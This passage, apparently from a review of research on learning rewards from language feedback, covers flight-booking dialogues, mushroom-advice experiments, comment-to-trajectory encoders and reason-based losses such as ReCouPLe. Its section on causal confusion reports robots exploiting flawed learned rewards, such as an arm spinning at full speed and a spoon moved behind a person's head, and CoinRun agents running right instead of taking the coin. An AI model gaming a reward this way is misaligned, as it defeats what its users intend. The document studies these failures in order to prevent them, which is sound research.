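To test the model on real language, Lin and colleagues paired online workers as customer and assistant. The customer received a random set of weights and described the best of three flights in free text. Each later round had three new flights, and the assistant could either guess the customer's choice or ask for another description. A correct guess earned 25 points, a wrong one lost 100, and asking for another description lost 20. The resulting dataset, FlightPref, contains 2,568 utterances from 813 games.

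The implementation needs a simple listener that maps words to flights and a simple speaker that maps weights to words. Both use BERT, a 2018 language model from Google, to encode the text. Summing over everything a customer might say is impossible, so the implementation sums over the short utterances in the training data instead.

They then measured how well each model's estimated weights carried over to new choices. For 1,000 random sets of three flights, they checked whether the estimated weights gave the same best flight as the true ones. Random guessing would match 33% of the time.

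| Model | Accuracy on new flights |
| --- | --- |
| Actions only (α = 1) | 52.8% |
| Reward description only (α = 0) | 57.8% |
| Both (α = 0.5) | 59.1% |
| Told 1 of the 8 weights | 43.0% |
| Told 2 weights | 51.5% |
| Told 3 weights | 60.2% |
| Told 4 weights | 64.7% |

The last four rows are oracles, which are given the exact values of some randomly chosen weights and treat all values of the others as equally likely. The full model does about as well as an oracle that knows three of the eight weights. It may have learned less than that comparison suggests, because customers tended to mention their most extreme preferences, which affect more choices than randomly chosen ones do.

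Adding actions to descriptions raises the score by only 1.3 points, although the difference is statistically significant. The comparison with alternative wordings seems to matter more. Two versions that predicted the weights directly from the words, without computing how likely the speaker was to choose them, scored 53.6% and 52.7%.

Actions become more useful as a game goes on because customers often repeat the same main preference, while each new choice of flight provides evidence about all eight features. In one round, the customer mentioned price and stops but wanted the flight that arrived latest, and only the action term picked up that the customer liked late arrivals. This evidence is reliable only when the listener infers the right flight from the customer's words, and the simple listener did so just 74% of the time. When Lin and colleagues skipped the rounds the listener got wrong,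 the full model's lead over the description-only model after six utterances grew from two points to six.

Different utterances suit different models. The description-only model did best on long messages, such as the one from a customer who would never choose to fly Delta or American. The action-only model did best on "the cheaper the better", which sounds like a general preference but gives little information about the other seven weights. Accuracy rises to 62.9% if an oracle picks the more accurate of the two models in each round. This shows there is room for improvement but overstates how much a real system could gain, because choosing the better of two imperfect estimates after seeing the right answer raises the score even if nothing in the message indicates which one to trust. In the request for "the cheap jetblue flight", for example, the airline could be a lasting preference or just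 a way to tell two cheap flights apart.

The test set also favours good communicators. Lin and colleagues evaluated the model on the 91 highest-scoring games, in which customer and assistant had understood each other best. The instructions had also asked players to imagine an assistant who would eventually book flights without asking, so customers had more reason to explain themselves than they would on an ordinary booking site. The accuracies measure how well the model infers the preferences of cooperative people who express themselves clearly, and they would probably be lower for everyone else.

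### How long the listener will be on its own

Lin and colleagues set α to 0.5 for every customer. Sumers and colleagues derive the balance from the speaker's situation instead. Their speaker is a guide who advises tourists on picking mushrooms. Each mushroom has one of three colours and one of three textures, and its value is the sum of the two. Green is worth 2 points, blue −2, spotted 1 and striped −1, while red and solid are worth nothing. The guide sees the three mushrooms in the first patch, but the tourist may go on alone to other patches. If the tourist visits H patches in total, the value of an utterance is

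U = (1/H) · U_present + (1 − 1/H) · U_future,

where U_present is the reward the tourist can expect in the first patch and U_future the average over all possible patches. H is called the horizon.

The guide can give an instruction ("take the spotted red one") or a description ("green is worth +2"). A literal tourist follows an instruction if that mushroom is there and otherwise picks at random. Suppose the first patch has a spotted red mushroom worth 1 point, a solid red one worth 0 and a striped blue one worth −3. The instruction earns 1 point there. The description leaves the tourist picking at random, for an average of −0.7, because nothing in the patch is green. The instruction is therefore better for a tourist who visits only this patch. But only a third of patches have a spotted red mushroom, so the instruction earns an average of 0.25 in later ones. Something green appears in 76% of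 patches, and the description earns about 1.3 in an average patch. Over four patches, the description scores higher, with an average of 0.8 against 0.4.

People behaved roughly as the model predicts, mostly giving instructions when H was 1 and descriptions when it was 2 or 4. The researchers kept data from 99 participants, who each advised 28 tourists, for 2,772 utterances in all. Participants chose their advice from menus, so the experiment tests inference from the choice of message but not the interpretation of free text.

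The researchers then had different listeners infer the value of each feature from a single utterance, and computed the average reward that the listener would earn in future patches:

| Listener | Future reward |
| --- | --- |
| Literal | 0.79 |
| Pragmatic, assumes H = 1 | 0.83 |
| Pragmatic, assumes H = 4 | 0.91 |
| Pragmatic, told the true H | 0.93 |
| Pragmatic, infers H from the utterance | 0.94 |

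The last listener weights every possible horizon by how well it explains the message, so an instruction suggests a short horizon and a description suggests a long one. It did slightly better than the listener that was given the true horizon, apparently because people didn't adjust to the horizon exactly as the theory predicts.

Nearly all of the improvement came from instructions. Compared with a literal reading, pragmatic inference raised the future reward by 0.42 points for instructions and lowered it by 0.07 for descriptions. The gain for instructions is large partly because a tourist who takes an instruction literally learns nothing about any other mushroom. A pragmatic tourist considers which feature values would make the instruction good advice, and can conclude from "take the spotted red one" that spots are probably good.

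A description already states the value of a feature, so it leaves less to infer, and the speaker model was wrong here in a way that did harm. It assumes that guides care only about the tourist's reward. Such a guide would exaggerate and say that spots are worth +2, because that makes the tourist more likely to pick a spotted mushroom. So when the listener is told "spotted is +1", it still treats +2 as plausible. Real participants almost always told the truth, even when a false statement would have earned the tourist more. Sumers and colleagues suggest adding a preference for true statements to the speaker model.

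### When the assumed speaker is wrong

The two flight customers might actually be choosing between "JetBlue" and "expensive" at random, just to identify the flight. A listener who assumes that they are describing their preferences then becomes 90% confident after one request but is right only half the time. If a customer happens to say "JetBlue" in three such rounds, the listener's odds rise to 729 to 1, even though the choice of words gave no evidence about preferences. The opposite mistake does less harm. If customers are describing their preferences and the listener assumes that they are only identifying flights, its confidence stays at 50%, so it misses useful information but doesn't become confident in something false.

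Milli and Dragan (2019), in *Literal or Pedagogic Human?*, prove a general version of this asymmetry. They compare a literal person, who simply acts on their preferences, with a pedagogic one, who acts so as to teach the robot. A literal robot assumes the first kind of person and a pedagogic robot the second. If U is the payoff that the person and the robot share, then

U(pedagogic person, literal robot) ≥ U(literal person, literal robot) ≥ U(literal person, pedagogic robot).

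The first inequality holds because the pedagogic person's actions help a literal robot at least as much as a literal person's actions do. The second holds because the literal robot is, by definition, the best possible interpreter of a literal person. Treating a pedagogic person as literal is therefore never worse than treating a literal person as pedagogic.

Milli and Dragan also tested the robots on data from 60 people who had walked a character across coloured tiles, some of them dangerous. Some participants knew that a learner would watch their route. The literal robot inferred which tiles were dangerous at least as well as the pedagogic one, even from the people who were trying to teach. Milli and Dragan think this is because people differ in how much they teach, but letting the robot estimate this for each person didn't help. They also found that a model can predict people's behaviour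 better and still lead to worse inferences about what those people want.

In the mushroom results, even the listeners with a fixed and often wrong horizon beat the literal one, which looks like a counterexample. They probably did better because a bare instruction, read literally, conveys so little that even a flawed speaker model helps. A route across safe tiles and a description of a mushroom feature are already good evidence when read literally, and in both cases the pragmatic reading did no better or slightly worse.

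### Language models as speakers and listeners

These models all assume that the speaker chooses from a short list of possible messages. Abi Nader and colleagues, whose QuickLAP system learns from drivers' spoken corrections, call it "not feasible" to specify how people produce free-form remarks from their preferences. They instead use a language model as a listener, which estimates how the speaker wants the reward weights to change. They refer to a speaker model only to justify this approach, arguing that people choose words that would move the robot's weights towards their own. In their study, some drivers said things like "move to the right lane", which doesn't correspond to any of the listed features.

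But a language model assigns a probability to any text, so it can also serve as the model of the speaker. *Where and What* (Lin, Wang et al., 2026) does this for a shopping assistant called SiPeR. For every item in view, a fine-tuned model computes how likely the customer's latest move would be if they wanted the item and if they didn't. The assistant ranks the items by the ratio of these two probabilities. If a customer looking at blue jeans agrees that the size is right but asks for other options, that counts against the jeans. On two datasets, SiPeR's first recommendation was correct 38.8% and 39.4% of the time, compared with 31.9% and 34.0% without this step.

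SiPeR does only part of what the flight model does. It infers which item the customer wants now but doesn't estimate weights that would apply in another shop. It also computes probabilities for a structured summary of each message, such as a request to compare two items, so it loses some of the exact wording before the inference begins.

Playing the speaker may also be the harder role. *How Hypocritical Is Your LLM judge?* (2026) compares the two roles on three tasks. Most models were much better at judging whether a reply handled a false assumption properly than at writing such a reply. This result only suggests a possible problem, because estimating how likely a customer is to say something is a different task from writing a good reply.

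Language models acting as listeners also have to combine evidence over several rounds. *Bayesian Teaching Enables Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Qiu, Sha and colleagues, 2025) tested this with a simplified version of the flight game, in which the model sees which flights a simulated customer chose but gets no verbal description. After five rounds, exact Bayesian inference predicted 81% of new choices. The best of eight language models predicted 58%, and most had barely improved since the first round. The models were from 2024 and 2025, so current ones may well do better.

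The researchers then fine-tuned three small models to imitate the Bayesian program's guesses, including its early mistakes. The models' accuracy rose from between 37% and 38% to between 68% and 76%. Fine-tuning on the correct answers raised it only to between 53% and 62%. The models also improved at hotel recommendations and online shopping, which they had not been trained on.

For reward learning, the estimated preferences matter more than the recommendation, and a model can recommend the right flight while misjudging the customer's preferences. *Bayesian Fine-tuning Yields Language Models that are as Bayesian as their Beliefs Allow* (2026) therefore examines the fine-tuned models' beliefs about the customer separately from their choices. Qiu and colleagues had already found that asking a model to rate each preference from 1 to 5 and then computing the recommendation from those ratings generally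 worked better than asking for a recommendation directly.

They also tried the models on 500 real people. The original models did well from the first round but then failed to improve, because they predicted that customers would want cheap flights, and most did. A model can therefore score well with real customers while learning almost nothing from what they say. Lin and colleagues had prevented this by assigning preferences at random, so that a customer was as likely to want an expensive flight as a cheap one.

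## Matching comments and behaviour in one vector space

The parsers and speaker models described so far all rely on a hand-prepared list of features, synonyms or possible messages. Yang and colleagues instead learn the link between words and behaviour from examples. They call remarks like "move farther from the stove" comparative language feedback, because each one compares what the robot did with something it could have done. One neural network turns the trajectory the user watched into a vector, and another turns the comment into a vector with the same number of entries. If training goes well, adding the two vectors gives the vector of a trajectory that stays farther from the stove.

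### Training the encoders

The two networks, called encoders, learn from triples of a trajectory A, a trajectory B and a sentence l about how B differs from A. "Move faster" is a correct description whenever B is faster than A, even if everyone wants the robot to slow down.

Let φ(A) be the vector of trajectory A, which the first encoder computes from camera images, the arm's own sensor readings and its actions. Let ψ(l) be the vector of the sentence, which comes from T5, a pretrained language model. Training minimises

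alignment loss = −ln σ(ψ(l) · (φ(B) − φ(A))).

This is the loss for pairwise comparisons with a dot product in place of the difference in rewards. It is small when the sentence's vector points the same way as the difference between the trajectories' vectors.

Suppose the vectors have only two entries, the first for distance from the stove and the second for speed. (Real encoders use many more, and nobody labels them.) If A is (−0.3, 0.4) and B is (0.5, 0.2), then B − A is (0.8, −0.2). If the encoder maps the comment "move farther from the stove" to (1, 0), the dot product is 0.8 and the loss is 0.37. If it maps the same comment to (0, 1), which would be right for "move faster", the dot product is −0.2 and the loss is 0.80.

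The encoders could also reduce the loss just by making every vector longer. To prevent this, a second term penalises trajectory vectors longer than 1 and keeps the length of comment vectors close to 1.

Yang and colleagues trained the trajectory encoder first, with T5 frozen, and then trained both together. They tested the encoders in two simulators, Robosuite, where a robot arm picks up a cube near a bottle, and Meta-World, where an arm pushes a button. A description counts as correct if the dot product is positive, so guessing would score 50%. On new trajectories and new sentences, the encoders scored 84.9% in Robosuite and 82.9% in Meta-World. When T5 stayed frozen throughout, the scores were 76% and 73%. They were probably lower because a general-purpose language model gives "move faster" and "move slower" similar vectors, while this method requires vectors that point in opposite directions.

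The new sentences were rewordings of familiar requests. The Robosuite data covered five features, such as the arm's height and its distance from the bottle, and the Meta-World data covered three. The scores therefore show that the encoders can handle new wording, such as "move at a lesser height", but not that they can handle features outside the data. The encoders still got the direction wrong for about one description in six, which means treating a complaint as a request for more of the same behaviour.

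### From a comment to a comparison

To learn a reward, the method first builds an imagined trajectory from the one that the user watched:

φ(imagined) = φ(watched) + ψ(l).

No robot has ever carried out this trajectory, and it exists only as a point in the vector space. The method then proceeds as if the user had seen both trajectories and preferred the imagined one. Under the Bradley–Terry model,

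P(imagined preferred to watched) = σ(r(φ(imagined)) − r(φ(watched))),

where r is a neural network that takes a trajectory vector and returns a reward. The first loss is the negative logarithm of this probability.

The second loss is based on the assumption that the user mentioned the most important improvement. Yang and colleagues draw other sentences from a stored collection, build an imagined trajectory from each, and train r to rank the trajectory built from the user's comment above the others. This is a simple version of pragmatic inference that doesn't require a full model of how people choose their words.

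To continue the two-dimensional example, suppose that the user watches a trajectory at (−0.5, 0.2) and says "move farther from the stove". The stored collection supplies "move faster" as the alternative. To keep the arithmetic simple, let r be linear with starting weights of (0.5, 1), so that the model begins by valuing speed twice as much as distance. One training step on both losses, with a step size of 1, changes the weights to (1.5, 0.38):

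| Trajectory | Vector | Reward before | Reward after |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Watched | (−0.5, 0.2) | −0.05 | −0.67 |
| Imagined, "move farther from the stove" | (0.5, 0.2) | 0.45 | 0.83 |
| Imagined, "move faster" | (−0.5, 1.2) | 0.95 | −0.30 |

The predicted chance that the user prefers the "farther" trajectory rises from 62% to 82% against the watched one and from 38% to 75% against the "faster" one. The first loss alone would have changed the weights to (0.88, 1), and speed would still have had the larger weight.

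The second loss lowered the weight on speed even though the user said nothing about it. If the collection also contains "move slower", the two alternatives together pull that weight towards zero. This amounts to assuming that people care more about what they mention than what they leave out, much like the rule of thumb in the shape-collecting game. The assumption can be wrong, because someone who cares most about speed will still bring up the stove if the robot is already moving at the right speed.

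### Too far in one step

With a linear reward, the first loss depends only on the comment, because

w·(φ(watched) + ψ(l)) − w·φ(watched) = w·ψ(l).

"Move farther from the stove" then has the same effect whether the robot brushed against the stove or passed a metre away. A neural network can do better because it can learn that extra distance stops helping at some point.

However, comment vectors that all have about the same length cause problems even for a neural network. Suppose a user wants a medium speed, at 0 on the speed axis. They see a trajectory at −0.5 and say "move faster", which produces an imagined trajectory at 0.5. Later they see one at 0.5 and say "move slower", which produces one at −0.5. If nothing else differs, the model learns both that 0.5 is better than −0.5 and that −0.5 is better than 0.5. Both comments were sensible, but each imagined trajectory overshot the speed the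 user wanted. "A bit faster" would help if its vector were shorter, but the length penalty discourages that. FLEX also ignores such wording, but it can learn the weights from demonstrations, whereas here the comments are the only evidence.

### Results with simulated users

Yang and colleagues first used the vector space without a reward model. After each comment, the program searched a fixed set of trajectories for the one whose difference from the current trajectory best matched the comment. Across 100 runs of 15 comments each, the trajectories improved but did not reach the best available. The program keeps no record of earlier comments, so it can cycle among good but suboptimal trajectories.

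A reward model avoids this because it trains on all the comments so far. In tests with three simulated users in each simulator, the model that learned from comments needed fewer queries to predict the users' choices well than one that learned from pairwise comparisons. The trajectory it ranked highest also reached the maximum true reward sooner, especially in Meta-World. Using both losses worked better than using either alone.

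Hirota, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Active Reward Learning and Iterative Trajectory Improvement from Comparative Language Feedback*, repeated the experiment with five simulated users in Robosuite and three in Meta-World. Models trained on comments again did better than those trained on comparisons. As the comparison-trained model received more data, it kept getting better at predicting choices, but the trajectories it ranked highest got worse. Hirota and colleagues think that it fitted typical trajectories at the expense of the extremes. That is a serious fault in a reward model, because a robot trained with it will learn to produce whatever scores highest.

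The simulations favour comments in several ways, though. The simulated user knows its own ideal trajectory and tends to comment on the feature where moving to that ideal would increase the reward most. In a comparison, it only picks the better of two random trajectories. Its comments also come from the same collection of sentences as the encoders' training data. Finally, its true reward is linear, so it always wants either more or less of each feature, never a medium speed, for example. This means the overshooting problem can't show up in the simulations.

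### Ten people and a spoon

The study with real users avoids some of these problems. Ten people worked with a robot arm that had to take a spoon off a wall without passing over a pan on the stove below. Each person answered 20 queries with comments and 20 with comparisons. Half the participants started with comments and the other half with comparisons. After every five queries, they rated the trajectory that scored highest under the current reward model.

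The area under the rating curve, which reflects early as well as final performance, was significantly larger with comments than with comparisons (p < 0.05). Yang and colleagues also report a 23.9% higher average score for comments on a separate questionnaire that participants filled in afterwards. It asked, for example, how quickly the robot adapted and how its learning affected their trust in it. Participants knew which method they were judging.

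Answering a query with a comment took 11.3% less time than with a comparison, including the typing, because people watched one trajectory instead of two. Nine of the ten participants called comments time-efficient, while one said so of comparisons. But eight found comparisons convenient, and six found comments convenient. Thinking of a comment apparently feels like more work than choosing between two trajectories, even when it is quicker. Response times also varied more with comments.

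With comments, the average rating fell between the fifth and the tenth query. Yang and colleagues suggest that the rating after five queries may have been too high by chance, or that people may have been more lenient when they had watched only five trajectories. They didn't test either explanation, and with ten people, a few generous ratings could produce such a dip.

The task also left little room for individual preferences. The instructions told everyone to have the robot pick up the spoon and avoid the pan, so participants could choose only the speed. The instructions also gave three sample comments, "move faster", "avoid the pan better" and "be more adept at picking up the spoon", which match the three features in the encoders' training data. If every comment asks for more or less of one of these features, there are only six possible messages, which can carry at most 2.6 bits. That is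 more than a comparison can carry, but much less than open-ended language can. The same ten people had also just finished another study in which they gave the robot up to ten comments, so they had practised giving comments but not making comparisons.

The study is decent evidence that comments can work better than comparisons when people talk about things the encoders already represent. It provides little evidence about users who want something unusual or describe it in an unexpected way.

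### Choosing what to show

In these experiments the user commented on randomly chosen trajectories. Hirota and colleagues instead pick the trajectory whose comment should reveal the most about the reward. They use the formula Bıyık and colleagues used for comparisons. It favours queries where the robot is unsure what the person will say but the person would be sure of their answer.

This requires a model of what people would say about any given trajectory. Hirota and colleagues assume a linear reward, with weights and trajectory vectors of about length 1. The best possible trajectory vector then equals the weight vector w, since no other vector of that length has a larger dot product with w. A comment is more likely the better its vector lines up with

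w − φ(watched),

which is the change that would take the robot from what it did to what the user wants. Unlike the linear version of the first loss, this model takes the watched trajectory into account. A user whose ideal speed is 0 should say "move faster" at −0.5 and "move slower" at 0.5. However, the researchers use it only to choose queries. They still train the final reward network on imagined trajectories.

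In simulation, choosing queries this way beat showing random trajectories. With ten people and the real robot, the questionnaire scores rose by 8.31% on average, but the improvement in trajectory ratings was not statistically significant. Each person saw 20 of only 32 available trajectories, so the two methods often had to show the same ones.

### What the vector space costs

The researchers had to collect 321 trajectories and prepare 496 sentences before anyone could give the real robot a comment. They trained on 192 of the trajectories and 297 of the sentences and kept the rest for validation and testing. GPT-3.5 produced most of the sentences by rewording a short handwritten list.

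A program then matched sentences to pairs of trajectories by measuring the arm's speed, its distance from the pan and how well it picked up the spoon. The 192 trajectories can form 18,336 pairs, and without the program people would have had to describe the pairs themselves. Because of this matching step, the experiments relied on designed features, although the encoders themselves don't need them, as Yang and colleagues point out.

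Every later user of the same robot in the same kitchen can reuse the encoders, so the data collection work per person falls as more people use them. One person who answers 20 queries and saves 11.3% of the time on each saves far less time than it takes to collect 321 trajectories. The approach makes more sense for a manufacturer that sells many copies of a robot, provided the encoders also work in kitchens they weren't trained on, which the study didn't test.

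Yang and colleagues acknowledge that the method only handles comments about objects in the pretraining data. If someone says "keep away from the kettle" but those scenes had no kettle, T5 still produces a vector and the reward model still trains on it, with no warning to the user that the robot has misunderstood. Vague remarks such as "be careful" are also a problem because they don't specify what should change.

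Newer methods use a pretrained large language model, so they don't need the description dataset. FLEX uses one to write code for a missing feature. *From Words To Rewards* (Martín-Urcelay, Krause and Ramponi, 2026) gives a language model the comment, the agent's path and the names and positions of nearby landmarks, and the model returns reward labels for individual positions. The method can therefore handle a comment like "the start is good, but the end is bad", which is hard to express as one vector for a whole trajectory. Someone has to supply the scene as text for these methods, whereas Yang and colleagues' encoder works directly from camera images.

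*Freeform Preference Learning for Robotic Manipulation* (2026) keeps the comparisons but lets people name what they are comparing, such as speed, safety or "formality of setup". The reward model takes the name as an input and scores the trajectory on that axis. A label such as "B is better on speed" closely resembles the triples that Yang and colleagues use for pretraining, which describe how two trajectories differ, but it also marks which one is better.

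### Coincidences in the vector space

The alignment loss has a weakness that doesn't show up in the accuracy scores. If the trajectories that stayed far from the stove also tended to be slow, as careful movements often are, the encoder could give "move farther from the stove" the vector (0.8, −0.6), which also encodes a request to slow down. For the pair with a difference of (0.8, −0.2), the dot product would be 0.76, almost as high as the 0.8 for the correct vector, and the description would still count as correct. But each time a user mentioned the stove, the imagined trajectory would also be slower, and the reward model would learn that the user likes slow movement.

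This is the red-box problem again, but it now arises before the user has said anything. Hwang and colleagues, whose method also places trajectories and language in one space, object that earlier work treats language as an extra input to the reward model and ignores the reasons behind preferences. Yang and colleagues' reward model never takes a comment as input, so the first objection is not quite right about their work. The second is fair, because nothing in their training separates the feature a comment names from the features that change along with it.

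## Using a stated reason to rule out coincidental features

The simplest way to tell which feature decided a person's choice and which were coincidental is to have the person pick the deciding feature from a list.

### Marking the features that mattered

To help rule out coincidental features, Basu and colleagues asked people which driving feature was most responsible for their choice. Their program treats the answer and the choice as independent given the reward weights, so someone who picks the wrong drive by mistake can still provide useful evidence by naming the right feature.

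Ten people each answered 20 queries with the feature question and 20 without it. The researchers fitted a reward to each set of answers and showed participants how a car would drive under each reward in ten new road situations. Participants chose the car trained with the feature question 74% of the time. That car's reward used up to 40 answers, compared with 20 for the other, so the result doesn't show that naming a feature is better than answering another comparison.

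Participants could also skip the feature question. In a simulation with one set of true weights, this option raised the probability the program assigned to weights near the true ones from 0.6 to 0.8. When the program also took possible skips into account in choosing its questions, the probability fell to 0.23. Basu and colleagues had expected this better model of the user to help, and suspect it interacted badly with their rule for choosing questions.

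Peng, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Pragmatic Feature Preferences*, also make use of the features that people leave out. Their participants compare mushrooms with six features, such as colour, weight and smell. A participant says which mushroom is better overall and which is better on each feature, and then describes the features that mattered for the choice. The reward model gives each feature its own reward, adds these up, and trains on

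loss = (1 − β) · comparison loss + β · sum of the feature losses,

where each feature loss is the Bradley–Terry loss for that feature alone. Setting β to 0.5 worked best.

The descriptions provide extra training pairs. Suppose someone prefers the large red box to the small blue one and mentions only size. The program swaps the colours to add a comparison that the original data lacked, between a large blue box and a small red one, with the large box still preferred. With k unmentioned features there are up to 2^k − 1 such swaps, so a description that mentions one of a mushroom's six features can provide 31 extra pairs.

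For the boxes, the loss on the original pair and the swapped pair together is

−ln σ(w₁ + w₂) − ln σ(w₁ − w₂),

where w₁ and w₂ are again the weights on size and colour. For any w₁, this is smallest when w₂ is 0. The weights (3, 0), (1.5, 1.5) and (0, 3) all had a loss of 0.05 on the original pair. With the swapped pair included, their losses are 0.10, 0.74 and 3.10. This works only if the unmentioned features really don't matter to the person.

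In simulations, this method needed fewer comparisons than the alternatives, and its advantage was largest when only one of the six features affected the reward. It also beat plain comparisons on Lin and colleagues' flight-booking data. For that test, GPT-4 read customers' descriptions and listed the features they mentioned.

Peng and colleagues then recruited 36 people, in three groups of 12, and again got the most accurate rewards from the full method. Participants had the reward function in front of them and had learned to calculate scores from it, so they could look up the right reasons. People who compared each feature took significantly longer than people who only compared mushrooms, but people who did this and also wrote descriptions did not. The researchers conclude that the richer questions don't take significantly more effort. But writing descriptions is unlikely to save time, so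 the groups were probably too small to measure effort.

Both methods need a list of features that people understand and a program can measure. Swapping also requires altering one feature without changing the others. This is easy with the colour of a box, but Peng and colleagues point out that it may be hard with the toxicity of a text.

### High accuracy, bad behaviour

A neural reward model can work without such a list, but it can pick up many more coincidental patterns. In *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, Tien, He and colleagues (2022) tested how much harm this does in three simulated robot tasks. They trained each reward model on 52,326 comparisons, labelled using a known true reward, and then trained a robot to maximise the learned reward.

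| Task | Reward model's accuracy on new comparisons | Robot's success with the learned reward | Robot's success with the true reward |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Reaching a target | 96.6% | 10% | 83% |
| Feeding a person | 97.6% | 60% | 99% |
| Scratching an itch | 92.8% | 1% | 97% |

In all three tasks, the learned reward scored the robot trained on it higher than the robot trained on the true reward, so the problem was in the reward model and not in the robot's training. In the reaching task, the arm folded up and spun as fast as it could because high speed was slightly correlated with high reward in the training data. The accuracy test missed this because its comparisons contained the same coincidences as the training data and included no arms spinning that fast.

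The reaching robot's performance improved almost in proportion to the number of irrelevant inputs, such as joint angles, that the researchers removed. They suggest asking people which features are irrelevant, which is close to asking for a reason. When simulated annotators answered less consistently, the robots did much worse even though the reward model's accuracy stayed high.

Reasons would not fix every failure that Tien and colleagues found. In the feeding task, the spoon nearly always approached the mouth from the front. The reward model learned the signed difference in position instead of the distance, so it gave the highest scores for moving the spoon behind the person's head. If someone explained a choice by saying that the spoon got closer to the mouth, they would name the right feature, but both readings of "closer" would still fit the training data. In another test, the reward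 model couldn't observe the food. The robot then brought the spoon to the mouth but spilled the food, and it succeeded 4% of the time instead of 97%. A complaint about spilling would not fix this, because the reward model would still have no information about the food.

*Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning* (2024) describes a related failure in CoinRun, a video game in which the coin is always on the right. A system trained on the game can learn to run right instead of getting the coin. A test can detect this kind of error only if it breaks the coincidence, for instance by moving the coin.

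### Splitting a trajectory along the reason

Hwang and colleagues, whose red and blue boxes introduced the problem, try to get the benefit of swapping without a list of features. Their method, ReCouPLe, represents a trajectory A as a vector φ(A), which a neural network computes and training adjusts. A frozen copy of the language model T5 turns the task description into a vector θ and the reason into a vector ψ. The reward is

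r(A) = φ(A)·θ.

ReCouPLe splits φ(A) into a part that points along ψ and a part at right angles to it. This also splits the reward in two:

r∥(A) = (φ(A)·ψ)(ψ·θ) / |ψ|², and r⊥(A) = r(A) − r∥(A).

The reason should account for the preference through r∥, while r⊥ covers everything else about the task.

Suppose the vectors have two entries, one for size and one for colour, where red is 2 and blue is 0. The reason "because it is large" is encoded as ψ = (1, 0), and the task vector is θ = (0.8, 0.6), so the model starts out rewarding both size and redness.

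| Box | Vector | Along the reason (r∥) | Remainder (r⊥) | Reward |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Large red | (2, 2) | 1.6 | 1.2 | 2.8 |
| Small blue | (1, 0) | 0.8 | 0 | 0.8 |
| Large blue | (2, 0) | 1.6 | 0 | 1.6 |
| Small red | (1, 2) | 0.8 | 1.2 | 2.0 |

The training data contains only the large red box and the small blue one. The model ranks them correctly with a gap of 2.0, so the ordinary comparison loss is just 0.13 and training changes the model little. When the colours are swapped, the model wrongly scores the small red box above the large blue one, 2.0 to 1.6.

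ReCouPLe replaces the ordinary loss with a reason loss, which applies the Bradley–Terry model to r∥ alone:

reason loss = −ln σ(r∥(A) − r∥(B)), where A is the preferred trajectory.

For the training pair the gap in r∥ is 0.8, so the loss is 0.37 and training increases the difference that size makes. This loss does nothing about colour. The equality variant of ReCouPLe therefore adds

equality loss = (r⊥(A) − r⊥(B))²,

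which is 1.44 here. Training can reduce it to zero by giving red and blue the same second entry. If that entry is 1 for every box, the large blue box scores 2.2 and the small red one 1.4, which is the right order.

The inequality variant is less strict. If a is the gap in r∥ and b is the gap in r⊥, it adds

inequality loss = −ln σ(a − b) − ln σ(a + b).

The second term is the ordinary comparison loss. The first penalises the model unless a, the gap along the reason, is larger than b, the gap in the remainder. In the example, a − b is 0.8 − 1.2 = −0.4, which equals the reward of the large blue box minus that of the small red one, because swapping the colours reverses the sign of b. The inequality variant amounts to Peng and colleagues' swap applied to vectors, with everything at right angles to the reason treated as unmentioned. Once a is well above b, the loss has little further effect on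 b.

A last term, the ratio regulariser, limits how much of the reward can lie along the reason:

ratio loss = max(0, |r∥| / (|r∥| + |r⊥|) − α).

Without the penalty, the network could satisfy the equality loss by discarding everything about the task except the stated reason. For the large red box, r∥ makes up 57% of the reward, so with α at 0.5 the penalty would be 0.07.

### Where the reason's direction gets its meaning

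The example assumes that the network already stores size in the first entry, but a real network begins training without this arrangement. If its training data contained only large red boxes and small blue ones, it could store redness along ψ, and all of these losses would be just as low.

A second task can prevent this. In Hwang and colleagues' experiments, the larger cube is always red when the robot has to pick it up and always blue when the robot has to place it in a bin. The stated reason in both tasks is that the cube is larger. If the model measured redness along ψ, it would fit the picking comparisons but contradict the placing ones. An ordinary reward model trained on both tasks could still learn to favour red cubes for picking and blue ones for placing.

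All of the paper's colour tests of ReCouPLe include a training task with the opposite pairing. So they show that a shared reason helps a model use variety across tasks, but not that a reason can resolve the original example, where every large box is red.

### What happened when the colours changed

The researchers trained on 1,000 comparisons per task in a simulator, with the size, colour and position of each cube as numerical inputs. They then swapped the colours and measured how often the reward model preferred the right trajectory:

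| Training | Picking, colours swapped | Placing, colours swapped |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Comparisons, one task | 54.0% | 83.0% |
| Comparisons, both tasks | 60.0% | 82.0% |
| Both tasks, naive reason loss | 62.0% | 80.0% |
| ReCouPLe, inequality | 63.3% | 80.7% |
| ReCouPLe, equality | 82.0% | 94.0% |

With the original colours, every method scored at least 94%, so an ordinary accuracy test would have shown almost no difference.

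The naive reason loss adds a second Bradley–Terry loss on φ(A)·ψ to the usual one. In the two-entry example, the large red box already scores 2 against 1 along the reason, so this loss is fairly low even though colour still affects the reward. Hwang, Korkmaz and colleagues explain in *Causally Robust Preference Learning with Reasons*, an earlier workshop version of the work, that nothing keeps the leftover dimensions from influencing the preference. They based this baseline on Peng and colleagues' feature comparisons but left out the swapped pairs, the part of that method that deals with coincidences. The baseline's poor result is therefore little evidence about how well Peng and colleagues' full method works.

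ReCouPLe's lead nearly disappeared when the researchers added pushing and pulling tasks. Averaged over the four tasks with swapped colours, the equality variant scored 87.8%, compared with 86.4% for plain comparisons. On pulling, the equality variant scored 86.0%, below both plain comparisons (90.7%) and the naive reason loss (91.3%). The inequality variant averaged 81.9%, and on picking it scored 60.0%, compared with 70.7% for plain comparisons. Perhaps four tasks provide enough variety for an ordinary model to separate size from colour by itself.

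The four-task setting also shows that the method depends mainly on the equality loss. Without it, average accuracy fell from 87.8% to 74.5%, well below the score for plain comparisons. Removing the ratio regulariser as well lowered accuracy only slightly further, to 73.0%. Making the stated reason explain the preference can evidently reduce accuracy if the remainder is still free to vary.

The advantage was much larger with camera images as input. In a test with two tasks, picking and pushing, the model trained on plain comparisons got only 16.7% of the colour-swapped picking pairs right, so it was mostly relying on colour. The naive reason loss got 29.0% and the equality variant 70.7%. With four tasks, the equality variant averaged 98.5%, compared with 70.5% for comparisons and about 89% for the naive reason loss. These results matter more than the ones with numerical inputs because images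 are closer to what a real robot has to work with.

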